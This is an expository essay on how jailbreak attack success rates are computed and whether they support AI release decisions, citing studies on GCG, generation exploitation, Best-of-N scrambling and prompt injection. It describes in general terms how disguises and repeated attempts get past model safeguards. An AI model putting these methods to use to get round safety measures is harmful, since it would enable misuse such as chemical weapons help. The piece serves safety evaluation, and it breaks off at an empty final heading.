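# Can a single robustness number support a safety claim about an AI system?

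## Robustness numbers and the safety claims built on them

A robustness number is a single figure for how well an AI system resists misuse, usually the share of harmful requests it refuses or the share of attacks on it that succeed. Developers publish these figures in the documents that accompany new models, outside testers use them to rank models, and companies consult the rankings when they choose a model to build on. Resisting 98 or 99 attacks in a hundred does not by itself show that a model is safe enough to release, though people often treat such a figure as a statement about safety. That conclusion also depends on assumptions about how the testers arrived at the number, who will attack the system and what happens when an attack works.

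### Safeguards and how people get past them

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text that writes replies to a user's message (the prompt). The text covers chemistry, microbiology and computer security, so a capable model can give real help to someone who wants to make a poison or break into a network. Developers try to prevent this with safeguards, meaning any measures intended to stop harmful output or use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, lists refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that check the model's reasoning before the reply is sent.

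A harmful message meets these measures one after another. An input filter, often a smaller model trained to recognise dangerous topics, scans the message and may block it. If the message passes, the main model should decline it, because the developer has trained it to refuse such requests. If the model answers anyway, an output filter scans the answer and can withhold it. Account monitoring works more slowly, with software or staff looking for suspicious patterns across many conversations and suspending the user. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) adds two further measures, removing dangerous material from the training text and restricting who gets access to the finished model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, describes combining safeguards at several stages as "defence-in-depth", meaning that the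 failure of one measure does less damage if others are in place.

A test result can depend heavily on which of these layers are running. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in the weeks before its release in November 2026 (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Some versions had the full production safeguards, and others lacked the separate classifiers that screen for biological misuse. On a set of requests about evading biosecurity screening, the production versions refused every time, but an early version without the classifiers rarely refused. The production results alone would not have revealed that one layer was barely working. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even with the classifiers off.

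A jailbreak is a way of prompting a system that gets past its safeguards. The attacker disguises a harmful request, for example by presenting it as fiction, claiming to be a safety inspector, using a rare language, or splitting it into innocent-looking questions over several messages. Testers call an attack single-turn if it fits in one message and multi-turn if it needs a conversation. They also distinguish static attacks, which stay the same whatever the target does, from adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs or revises based on the target's defences and responses.

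Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it. Developers do it with their own staff, hired specialists, automated attackers and the public. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that Gray Swan was offering $300,000 in prizes for tactics that jailbreak models from the leading AI companies.

### Computing an attack success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that an attack gets an AI system to answer within a stated number of attempts. To compute it, testers need a list of harmful requests, one or more attacks, a fixed number of attempts and a judge (the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a success).

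Replies can be hard to judge because they may be vague, wrong or half complete. One approach is to break the decision into small parts. Scale Labs, a research group at the data company Scale AI, built a benchmark called FORTRESS from 1,010 adversarial prompts, and its automated judge answers four to seven yes-or-no questions for each prompt. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, advise testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they start. They also recommend scoring the user's request separately from the model's reply, since a seriously harmful request may get a nearly harmless answer.

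Suppose testers choose ten harmful requests and make five attempts at each, fifty attempts in all. The judge finds four successes.

| Request | Attempts | Successes | Success rate on this request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 2 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| No. 7 | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| The other eight | 5 each | 0 | 0% |

Four of the fifty attempts succeeded, which is 8%. Averaging over the ten requests gives the same figure. The last column estimates the per-request failure probability, the chance that one attempt at a given request yields harmful output, and the mean of these estimates is (0.2 + 0.6 + 8 × 0) / 10 = 0.08. This is an estimate of ASR@1, the success rate of an attacker who gets one attempt per request. ASR@5 counts a request as broken if at least one of five attempts succeeds. That happened with two of the ten requests, so the same fifty attempts give an ASR@5 of 20%.

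In general, let there be n requests with N attempts at each, and let sᵢⱼ be 1 if the judge counts attempt j at request i as a success and 0 if not. Then:

- ASR@1 ≈ (1/nN) × Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ
- ASR@N = (1/n) × the number of requests i with at least one sᵢⱼ equal to 1

Averaging over attempts and averaging over requests give the same result here only because every request got the same number of attempts. In an open contest, participants choose how many attempts to make on each request, and organisers usually pool the attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, reports 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%, for a contest that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026. Each user message counted as an attempt. About 26% of participants (1,179 of 4,508) managed at least one break. A report on the contest could accurately lead with either percentage.

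### A figure of 1.4%

The running example will be a figure from the same tracker. Gray Swan lists a result of 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on its benchmark of chemical misuse safeguards. It defines the measure as the "chance of a break within one attempt", so the figure is the same kind of measure as the 8% in the example above, not the 20%. Taken at face value, it means that about 14 in a thousand attempts succeed.

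The benchmark covers single-turn and multi-turn jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons, and Gray Swan has run it on 54 models. The company keeps the test items private so that they do not end up in the training data of later models. The attacks come from its public contests, where people competing for money devised them against real systems, so the test is more demanding than a list of bluntly worded requests. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest in the field. Its *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers adversarial testing with findings rigorous enough to cite in their own model documentation, and is aimed at firms whose safety claims must withstand public scrutiny.

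Developers publish their own test results for new models in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on robustness, with one evaluation for static jailbreaks and another for multi-turn jailbreaks. The card opens with a *Safety Overview*, in which OpenAI reports that the model reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability and that the company significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions as a result. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for a later model in the same series, also covers both dangerous capabilities and safeguards. It includes threat modelling, an account of who might attack, what they want, and what access, skill and budget they have. In SecureBio's test, GPT-6.2 refused 100% of the screening-evasion requests with production safeguards on. Readers therefore see percentages alongside judgements about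 safety, and can easily take the percentages as proof of the judgements.

### Three claims that a number may have to carry

The most modest safety claim is that one system is safer than another. On Gray Swan's chemical benchmark, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon has a rate of 5.7%, about four times that of GPT-6.2 Astra. Oathout and colleagues found a far wider gap on 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, produced a violation 44% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the two best closed models. Such comparisons help people choose between systems. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents its index, which combines five evaluations into one score, for that purpose. But a comparison doesn't show how dangerous either system is, because even the better one may be dangerous, and the worse one may be harmless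 if it lacks the knowledge to help anyone.

A developer may instead claim that a system meets a threshold, a level fixed in advance that it must reach before release. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, credited xAI with putting quantitative thresholds into its safety framework but objected that the framework did not specify what would follow from a breach. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that the frameworks of five large developers, including xAI, still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. Where a threshold exists, checking a number against it is simple. If a company required a rate below 2% in each domain, GPT-6.2 Astra would pass Gray Swan's chemical test with 1.4% and fail the biological one with 2.9%. With a limit of 3%, it would pass both. Justifying either limit is harder, because it requires some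 view of how much harm each would let through.

That view is itself a claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after safeguards are in place, and anyone who releases a powerful model makes a judgement about it, whether stated or implied by the release. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at the Critical level requires stronger safeguards during development and before release, and that the company delayed parts of the work for several weeks while it strengthened and tested them. OpenAI then released the model, a decision that needs more support than a favourable comparison with last year's model.

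### From a good number to acceptable risk

How does a low attack success rate get from the test report to the conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable? Writing out the risk makes the route visible. For each harmful request i, let aᵢ be the number of attempts that attackers will make in real use, pᵢ the per-request failure probability, and hᵢ the average harm that a success would cause. Then:

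Residual risk = Σᵢ aᵢ × pᵢ × hᵢ

A robustness number is a single average, p, from a test, and doesn't give any of these terms individually. The argument is that the risk is small because p is small. It replaces the sum with A × p × h, where A is the total number of attempts and h is a typical harm. This replacement is justified if five premises hold, which the next five sections test in order.

1. The number measures what it says. When Gray Swan's judge records a break, the model has given real help with a chemical weapon, and when it records none, the model has not.
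2. The average represents the requests and attempts behind it. A rate of 1.4% could mean that every request fails about once in 71 attempts, or that a few requests fail often and the rest never do. The argument treats these two cases as the same.
3. Few or no failures in testing mean few in use. A test contains a limited number of attempts, while a popular chatbot receives messages from many millions of people, so the argument has to carry a rate from a small sample over to a far larger population.
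4. The tested attacks represent future ones. Gray Swan takes its attacks from contests that have already happened. Attackers next year will have had more time, and they will know how the current defences work.
5. Failures are about equally harmful. The rate counts each break once, whether the answer repeats what a textbook contains or solves the problem on which a would-be poisoner was stuck.

Even if we grant all five, someone must still estimate A and h and decide how much expected harm is tolerable. Developers increasingly present that reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

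## What the number measures, and when two numbers can be compared

The first premise, that the number measures what it is supposed to measure, requires more than a reliable judge. Anyone who relies on Gray Swan's 1.4% for chemical misuse also needs to know what kinds of attempts and requests the percentage covers. Testers can count every break correctly and still get both of these wrong, and the problem is greater when someone compares two such figures.

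### What a rate estimates

An attack success rate describes the attempts testers made, but people quote it because they want to know about attempts nobody has made yet. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens this inference to one drawn from a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. Those figures describe the people in the trial. A doctor who prescribes the new drug also assumes that the difference would appear among patients in general. Calling the drug better requires a further assumption, since three-year survival leaves out side effects and cost.

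For an AI system, the quantity behind the rate is the probability that an attack succeeds on a harmful request from some wider population. Chouldechova and colleagues write it as α (alpha). To pin it down, they say, testers need a threat model with three parts:

- the success criteria, which state exactly what kind of reply counts as harmful for a given request
- the goal distribution, which says what harmful requests attackers make and how often they make each one
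- the conditions, such as the attacker's access, the system's settings and the number of attempts

In a test, the judge approximates the success criteria, the list of requests serves as a sample from the goal distribution, and the set-up imitates the conditions.

On this account, two rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and if each rate estimates its quantity accurately, which is measurement validity. A trial that compared two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it enrolled. A tester who defined harmful replies badly, for example as those containing the word "hibiscus", could measure the rate of such replies perfectly and learn nothing about safety.

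Sampling error also adds uncertainty. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that widely used sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 items. They calculate that if 75 of 150 requests succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%. A larger set narrows that interval, but it doesn't fix a mismatch between two quantities or a judge that keeps making the same mistake.

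### Different quantities under one name

The clearest mismatch that Chouldechova and colleagues found is in a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, *Catastrophic jailbreak of open-source LLMs via exploiting generation*. Huang's team tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. An established method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), searches for a string of odd-looking characters that makes the model more likely to comply when added to a request. The team's own method, generation exploitation, varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. Generation exploitation scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31.

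The two figures are based on different numbers of replies per request. For GCG, the team ran 500 steps of the search on each request and then took a single reply. For generation exploitation, it tried 49 settings and took eight replies from each, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising reply, and the judge ruled only on that one. So the comparison is roughly between an ASR@392 and an ASR@1. If a request yields a harmful reply once in a hundred tries on average, the chance of getting at least one in 392 tries is 98%. The gap between 0.89 and 0.31 is therefore weak evidence about which method is the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that also gives GCG 392 tries, using the different strings its search produces along the way.

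They also reran the experiment on two sizes of Llama 2 to find out what the settings contributed. The success rate of a single reply stayed near 0.2 across almost all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is enough to produce a success over dozens of tries.

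Across the jailbreak literature, elaborate attacks may beat plain requests mainly because they get more tries. *Comprehensive assessment of jailbreak attacks against LLMs* (Chu et al., 2024) compared 17 methods on eight models and counted a request as broken if any of about fifty tries worked. Its baseline, the harmful request with no disguise, got one try and succeeded for 31% of the requests on Llama 2 7B Chat. Chouldechova and colleagues put the same 160 requests to that model fifty times each, unmodified, at a high "temperature" (the main setting for randomness). At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had reached 88% on that model, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The judges in the two studies were not identical, so the five-point gap between 83% and 88% means little. But a reader who saw only the 31% would form a very different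 idea of how safe the model is from one who saw only the 83%.

Details that a paper might not mention can also change the success rate. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG several times against one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, varying settings such as the template that formats the conversation and the numerical precision of the model's weights. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% without a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's first message).

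Testers sometimes have good reason to test models under different conditions. For its safety index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those services include, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. The aim is to simulate a motivated attacker, who can download an open model and leave the filters off. The results can be compared to judge which model is easier for an attacker to misuse, but they would mislead a hospital that plans to run an open model behind its own filters.

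Gray Swan's figures are well suited to comparison because the definition specifies the number of attempts and the models face the same benchmark. Whether the figures are also valid measurements depends on the requests and the judge.

### "Harmful" requests that break no rule

Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten for each of 16 categories. Without any disguise, the requests succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model, and between 80% and 94% of the time in some categories. Either the models had almost no safeguards in those categories, or the requests were not harmful.

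Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and judged many of them harmless. The adult-content category included questions about how to use adult dating apps successfully and how subscriptions to adult websites work. A helpful answer to either would not violate the policies on any reasonable reading. In the political activities category, Chu and colleagues had reported attack success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and noted the contrast with OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the ten requests behind that figure would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A model that refused that one request and answered the other nine would have made no clear mistake, but the resulting 90% attack success rate would make it look very unsafe.

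Errors of this kind make a system look worse than it is, and they can also make it appear to improve when it hasn't. If a developer trains a model to refuse questions about dating apps, its attack success rate will fall, but the model will be just as useful as before to someone planning a poisoning. A test set can also make a system look better than it is, if it contains requests so blunt and familiar that any recent model refuses them. Beyer and colleagues describe popular test sets as repetitive, straightforward and mostly in English, and add that AdvBench, one of the most used, also contains questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries.

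Requests for help with chemical weapons leave less room for dispute about whether the topic is dangerous. But Chouldechova and colleagues could check the requests from Chu's team only because the team had published them, and outsiders cannot repeat that check on Gray Swan's benchmark. Gray Swan has a sound reason for keeping its items private, but readers must take their quality on trust unless an independent reviewer inspects them in confidence.

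### How a judge's errors move the rate

Even with good requests, the rate depends on two properties of the judge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags.

Take 1,000 replies from a system whose true success rate is α. Of these, 1,000 × α are harmful, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them. The remaining 1,000 × (1 − α) are harmless, and it flags a fraction FPR of those. Adding the two groups and dividing by 1,000 gives the rate that the testers should expect to report:

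Expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two equally safe systems. For each system, half the replies are harmful and the judge labels 80% of replies correctly.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Share of replies judged correctly | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected measured rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

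Systems A and B each give 50 harmful replies and 50 harmless ones. From A, the judge flags 38 of the harmful replies and 8 of the harmless ones, 46 in all. From B, it flags 45 harmful and 15 harmless replies, 60 in all. The totals differ only because the judge's error rates differ between the two systems, but a reader would conclude that B is considerably less safe. The judge is 80% accurate on both, so reporting its accuracy would not have exposed the problem.

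The formula implies that if a judge has the same error rates on both systems, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR), so a decent judge would understate the gap but keep the systems in the right order. There is good evidence, however, that judges' error rates often differ between systems. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) noticed that Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of giving safe replies, and their judges often mistook these for harmful ones. This rarely happened with other models. With a rule-based judge, their adaptive attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, so the choice of judge changed which model appeared safer.

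Beyer and colleagues looked for the same effect on a large scale. They had two widely used judges rate about 5.3 million replies and compared the resulting success rates. The judges' verdicts diverged by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models, even though all the models in one comparison were derived from Mistral 7B. Some attacks seem especially likely to mislead judges. For example, attacks that add strings of gibberish may lead a model to ramble or invent things, and a judge can mistake a confident but worthless reply for real help.

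Beyer and colleagues point out that false positives distort results more when an attack gets many tries, because each reply is another chance for a false positive. A judge with a false positive rate of 1% will flag at least one of fifty harmless replies about 40% of the time. False positives may also have inflated the 83% that Chouldechova and colleagues got by plain resampling, although the fifty-try methods in their comparison would benefit in the same way.

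How much could judge error matter for a figure as low as 1.4%? Rearranging the formula gives the true rate in terms of the measured one:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If the judge catches every harmful reply but wrongly flags 1.4% of harmless ones, the true rate is zero, and every recorded break is a false alarm. If it instead raises no false alarms but misses half of the harmful replies, the true rate is 2.8%, twice the published figure. Either judge would classify 98.6% of all replies correctly, so when successes are rare, a reader can learn very little from a judge's high overall accuracy. A safety claim needs the TPR, since a judge that misses harmful replies makes the system look safer than it is. The TPR is also the harder rate to estimate, because testers need replies that experts have confirmed to be harmful, and a well-defended model produces few of them.

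### Scores that combine several tests

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which appeared on 1 December 2026, adds another step between the replies and the number. It draws on four public evaluations (versions of FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) and one of the company's own, which tests whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. The evaluations contain harmful requests and harmless ones on similar subjects. Artificial Analysis combines the refusal rate on the harmful requests with the compliance rate on the harmless ones in a weighted mean that gives more weight to refusals. It includes harmless requests because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. The index avoids much of the trouble with requests that break no rule by leaving out topics where the right response is a matter of judgement, such as bias and manipulation.

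A weighted mean lets a strength in one component make up for a weakness in another. Suppose the weights were 70% for refusals and 30% for compliance (both the weights and the models here are invented):

| | Refuses harmful requests | Answers harmless requests | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 98% | 80% | 0.7 × 98 + 0.3 × 80 = 92.6 |
| Model Q | 93% | 95% | 0.7 × 93 + 0.3 × 95 = 93.6 |

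Model Q comes out ahead on the combined score, although it answers seven harmful requests in a hundred and model P answers two. A company that wants an assistant for its staff may well prefer Q. But the combined score puts the models in the wrong order for someone who wants to know how much help each would give an attacker. An average over harmful requests alone can also hide an important difference. A model that refused everything in three equally weighted tests and 80% in a fourth would average 95%, the same as a model that refused 95% in all four. If the fourth test covered biological weapons, few people would regard the two as equally safe.

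*FORTRESS* (2025), one of the index's components, reports two scores out of 100 for each model: an average risk score for its replies to harmful prompts and an over-refusal score for its refusals of harmless ones. Lower is better for both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 14.09 for risk and 21.8 for over-refusal, and OpenAI's o1 had 21.69 and 5.2. One way to combine the two scores is to subtract each from 100 and take a weighted mean. With equal weights, o1 ranks higher (86.6 to 82.1), but with 70% of the weight on risk, Claude 3.5 Sonnet does (83.6 to 83.3). The ranking changes with the weights, although the models' behaviour is the same.

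Scale AI avoids the choice on its FORTRESS leaderboard by ranking models on risk alone and printing the over-refusal score in parentheses. HiveTrace, which ranks the filters that developers put around models, merges its scores with a harmonic mean so that an easy test set cannot hide a poor result on a hard one. A harmonic mean penalises uneven scores more heavily than an ordinary average does. For scores of 100 and 60, it gives 75 instead of 80. But two scores of 75 also give 75, so a reader can't tell the two cases apart from the merged score.

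### The Resilience Gap

MLCommons, a consortium that builds shared benchmarks for the AI industry, takes a difference between two rates. The draft version of its jailbreak benchmark appeared in October 2025, described by Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*. Testers first put 1,200 requests in 12 hazard categories to a model as they stand and record the share of replies that are safe. They then disguise each request with a range of known jailbreak tactics and measure the share again with the same judge. The headline metric is the Resilience Gap:

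Resilience Gap = safe rate without attacks − safe rate under attack

Across 39 open-weight models, the safe rate averaged 79.9% without attacks and 60.1% under attack, a gap of 19.8 percentage points. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* presents this gap as the first industry-standard way to quantify what jailbreaks do to a model's safety. Because each model serves as its own baseline, the gap isolates the effect of the attacks from the model's general tendency to answer harmful requests, which an attack success rate alone does not do.

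But the difference between two safe rates doesn't show how high either rate is. A model whose safe rate falls from 99% to 89% under attack has a gap of 10 points, and one that falls from 60% to 55% has a gap of 5. By this metric the second model is more resilient, even though it gives unsafe replies 45% of the time under attack, compared with 11% for the first. Goel and colleagues' averages show the same pattern. Of the 12 hazard categories, sexual content had the smallest gap, at 6.4 points, but also the lowest safe rate under attack, at 52.9%. Hate had the largest gap, at 25.7 points, yet its safe rate under attack was 63.2%, among the better ones. Goel and colleagues publish both rates along with the difference. Quoting the gap alone is risky because a developer could narrow it by making a model worse at handling undisguised requests.

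The gap also depends on which tactics the test includes. The benchmark weights every tactic equally, and Goel and colleagues found that the two most effective had a large impact while the least effective had almost none. Adding more weak tactics would therefore shrink the gap even if the models didn't change.

The judge's errors also affect the comparison. On 921 items that the team had disguised with the attack tactics, the judge labeled 17.1% of unsafe replies as safe and 29.7% of safe replies as unsafe. Its FPR must be lower on replies to undisguised requests, because with an FPR of 29.7% the formula above would never produce a measured rate below 29.7%, and the average measured rate of unsafe replies without attacks was 20.1%. Some of the measured gap may come from this difference in FPR.

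The possible effect is large. Applying the published error rates to the 39.9% of replies that the judge flagged under attack gives a true rate of about 19%. If the judge had the same miss rate but an FPR of 5% on undisguised requests, the 20.1% it reported there would also correspond to a true rate of about 19%, and the attacks would have had no effect. That is implausible, given the other evidence that jailbreaks work, and error rates from one small sample may not carry over exactly to the full test. Still, the published figures don't show how much of the 19.8-point difference is real. MLCommons lists among the draft's limitations that the judge's error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". Goel and colleagues also state that the grades are not meant as an assessment of risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

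### How much better protocols can repair

A defender of robustness numbers can accept these criticisms as a list of things to fix, and many of the critics agree. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define the quantity before they measure it, check that complying with each request would meet the success criteria, and report the judge's performance separately for each system and attack. Where the judge's errors differ, statistical methods can correct for them, and the rearranged formula above is the simplest. Beyer and colleagues ask for larger test sets, matched attack budgets and more than one judge. They also want a person to check a sample of verdicts by hand for each new attack or defence, and they consider about 100 replies manageable.

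The MLCommons paper *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for picking attacks without explaining why, so that well-known attacks dominate and less familiar ones go untested. It sorts single-turn attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model, assigns each prompt to exactly one category, and proposes that testers sample evenly across categories and report results for each. MLCommons (2026), summarising the work, says that trial runs revealed blind spots in the judge that its overall scores had hidden.

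These repairs would fix much of what went wrong in the cases above. Stating the number of tries would have prevented the comparison of 0.89 with 0.31, and reviewing the requests would have caught the questions about dating apps. But holding the set-up constant is not enough. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, who built the HarmBench test suite in 2024, found that measured success falls as replies get longer, so they asked testers to fix the length. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge is wrong, since extra words at the end of a harmful reply rarely make it harmless. If so, fixing the length gives everyone the same error without removing it.

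Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own demands. Attacks are expensive to run, and a small test can be enough when an effect is large. Fifty requests, for example, were enough to show that attacks tailored to a model reach very high success rates. Research on image generation also advanced quickly despite widely criticised metrics. These are fair arguments for accepting rough numbers in research, where later studies can correct a wrong result. They carry less weight for a release decision, which a developer makes once, on the evidence available at the time. Rough methods are also fine for red-teaming that only looks for vulnerabilities, because one confirmed break proves that a break is possible, regardless of the other results.

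Some faults would remain under any protocol. Publishing the weights of a composite score lets readers disagree with them, but no experiment can establish how many refused homework questions are as bad as one answered question about nerve agents. A judge of whether an attack succeeded can only be as accurate as the definition it applies, and experts who agree that chemical weapons are harmful may still disagree about whether a partial or widely available answer counts as help. Testers can cover every known category of attack evenly, but real attackers don't spread their requests evenly, and nobody can draw a representative sample because there is no record of what they will ask for.

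## How an average hides the requests that fail

Gray Swan's 1.4% is an average over many requests for help with chemical weapons. The second premise is that such an average represents the requests and attempts behind it. This can be false even when testers choose every request well and the judge makes no mistakes, because two systems with the same average may behave very differently when an attacker tries again. They can differ in how many requests fail once in ten thousand attempts, how many once in a hundred, and how many nearly every time. An attacker's success rate on one attempt gives only the mean of the distribution of failure probabilities across requests.

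### Trying the same request again

Suppose one attempt at a request succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Hence:

Chance of at least one success in N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This is how generation exploitation could turn a 1% chance per attempt into a 98% chance over 392 attempts. ASR@N for a whole test is the average of this quantity over the n requests:

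ASR@N = (1/n) × Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N]

For any N above 1, the result depends on how widely the pᵢ differ as well as on their mean.

### Three systems with the same 1.4%

Three invented systems, Even, Split and Mixed, each have an ASR@1 of 1.4%. In Even, every request has p = 0.014. In Split, 1.4% of requests always fail and the rest never do. In Mixed, p follows a Beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, α and β. (This α is unrelated to the true success rate in the formulas for judge error.) The mean of a Beta distribution is α/(α + β), so α = 0.2 and β = 14.09 give a mean of 0.014. Half the requests in Mixed have a p below about 0.0015, and about 3% have a p above 0.1.

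| System | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@50 | ASR@100 | ASR@1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 76% | about 100% |
| Mixed | 1.4% | 10% | 26% | 35% | 58% |
| Split | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Even and Split are the two extremes. For a given average, ASR@N is highest when all requests are equally likely to fail, because when some are likelier to fail than others, more of the extra attempts are wasted on requests that would have failed anyway. So a published ASR@1 of 1.4% is compatible with any ASR@1000 from 1.4% to almost 100%.

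An attacker who wants one particular thing from Even will eventually get it. Half of such attackers succeed within 50 attempts, which a script can make in minutes. Against Split, most attackers will never succeed however long they try, but a few succeed immediately. Those few are hard to catch because they leave no failed attempts for account monitoring to detect. Mixed answers some attackers almost immediately and others only after thousands of attempts.

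Split, Even and Mixed also need different repairs. A developer with Split needs to find the requests that always fail, which may share a cause, such as a topic that the input filter was never trained on. Fixing that cause could bring the rate to zero. Even has no such group of requests. Halving every p to 0.7% lowers its ASR@50 from 51% to 30% but leaves ASR@1000 above 99%, so limiting the number of attempts may help more than further training. Mixed needs both kinds of repair. The cause of the failures matters as well as their spread. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that two attacks with similar success rates may exploit different vulnerabilities and call for different defences.

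The average is enough to judge the risk from an attacker who would accept an answer to any harmful request. If that attacker tries 50 different requests picked at random, the chance of at least one success is 51% against each of the three systems. The average is not enough when the attacker has a fixed goal, which is the more natural worry with chemical weapons.

### What real models look like

Tests that repeat each request many times suggest that real models resemble Mixed more than either extreme. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. For each request, each model first gave one reply by always picking the most likely next word, then 10,000 replies sampled with ordinary randomness.

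| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama and Qwen have the same rate of harmful replies when each request is tried once, but after 10,000 tries, the shares of requests that have produced at least one harmful reply differ by ten percentage points. Phi-4 starts close behind them, yet nearly three-quarters of its requests never produced a harmful reply. If every request had a 1% chance of producing one on each try, almost none would have gone 10,000 tries without one. The count of requests that produced a harmful reply may be somewhat too high, because the judge sometimes flags harmless replies and those errors add up over 10,000 tries.

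Attacks on a commercial model show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Strong attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, the rates for ten and a hundred attempts would have been about 38% and 99%. The lower observed rates mean that the model was much harder to break in some cases than in others, which a reader could not learn from the 4.7% alone.

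### Best-of-N and the power law

Interest in these curves goes back to *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The attack scrambles some letters in a harmful request, changes capitals at random and sends the result, then repeats this with new changes until the model complies or N attempts are used up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of 159 HarmBench requests when each was sent once, unaltered. The attack succeeded on 41% of the requests with 100 altered versions of each, and on 78% with 10,000. The researchers checked by hand the replies that their judge had flagged, so false positives explain little of that rise.

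They also found that the rise was regular. On most models it followed a power law:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the type of input. When the success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of requests still unbroken, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts that share by about the same factor. Hughes and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the text results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Their predictions were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to break.

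This regularity is odd because the chance that a single request remains unbroken after N attempts is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, re-analysed the data from Hughes's team and confirmed that individual requests do follow the exponential, and that the power law appears only in the average. Requests with a high p break early, so as N grows, the unbroken share consists increasingly of requests with a tiny p and declines ever more slowly.

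Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of requests with probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0. The theorem explains why Llama 3 8B, an exception in the original data, broke faster than any power law. It failed on every request within the allowed attempts, so there was no group of resistant requests to slow the curve.

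### Forecasting many attempts from a few

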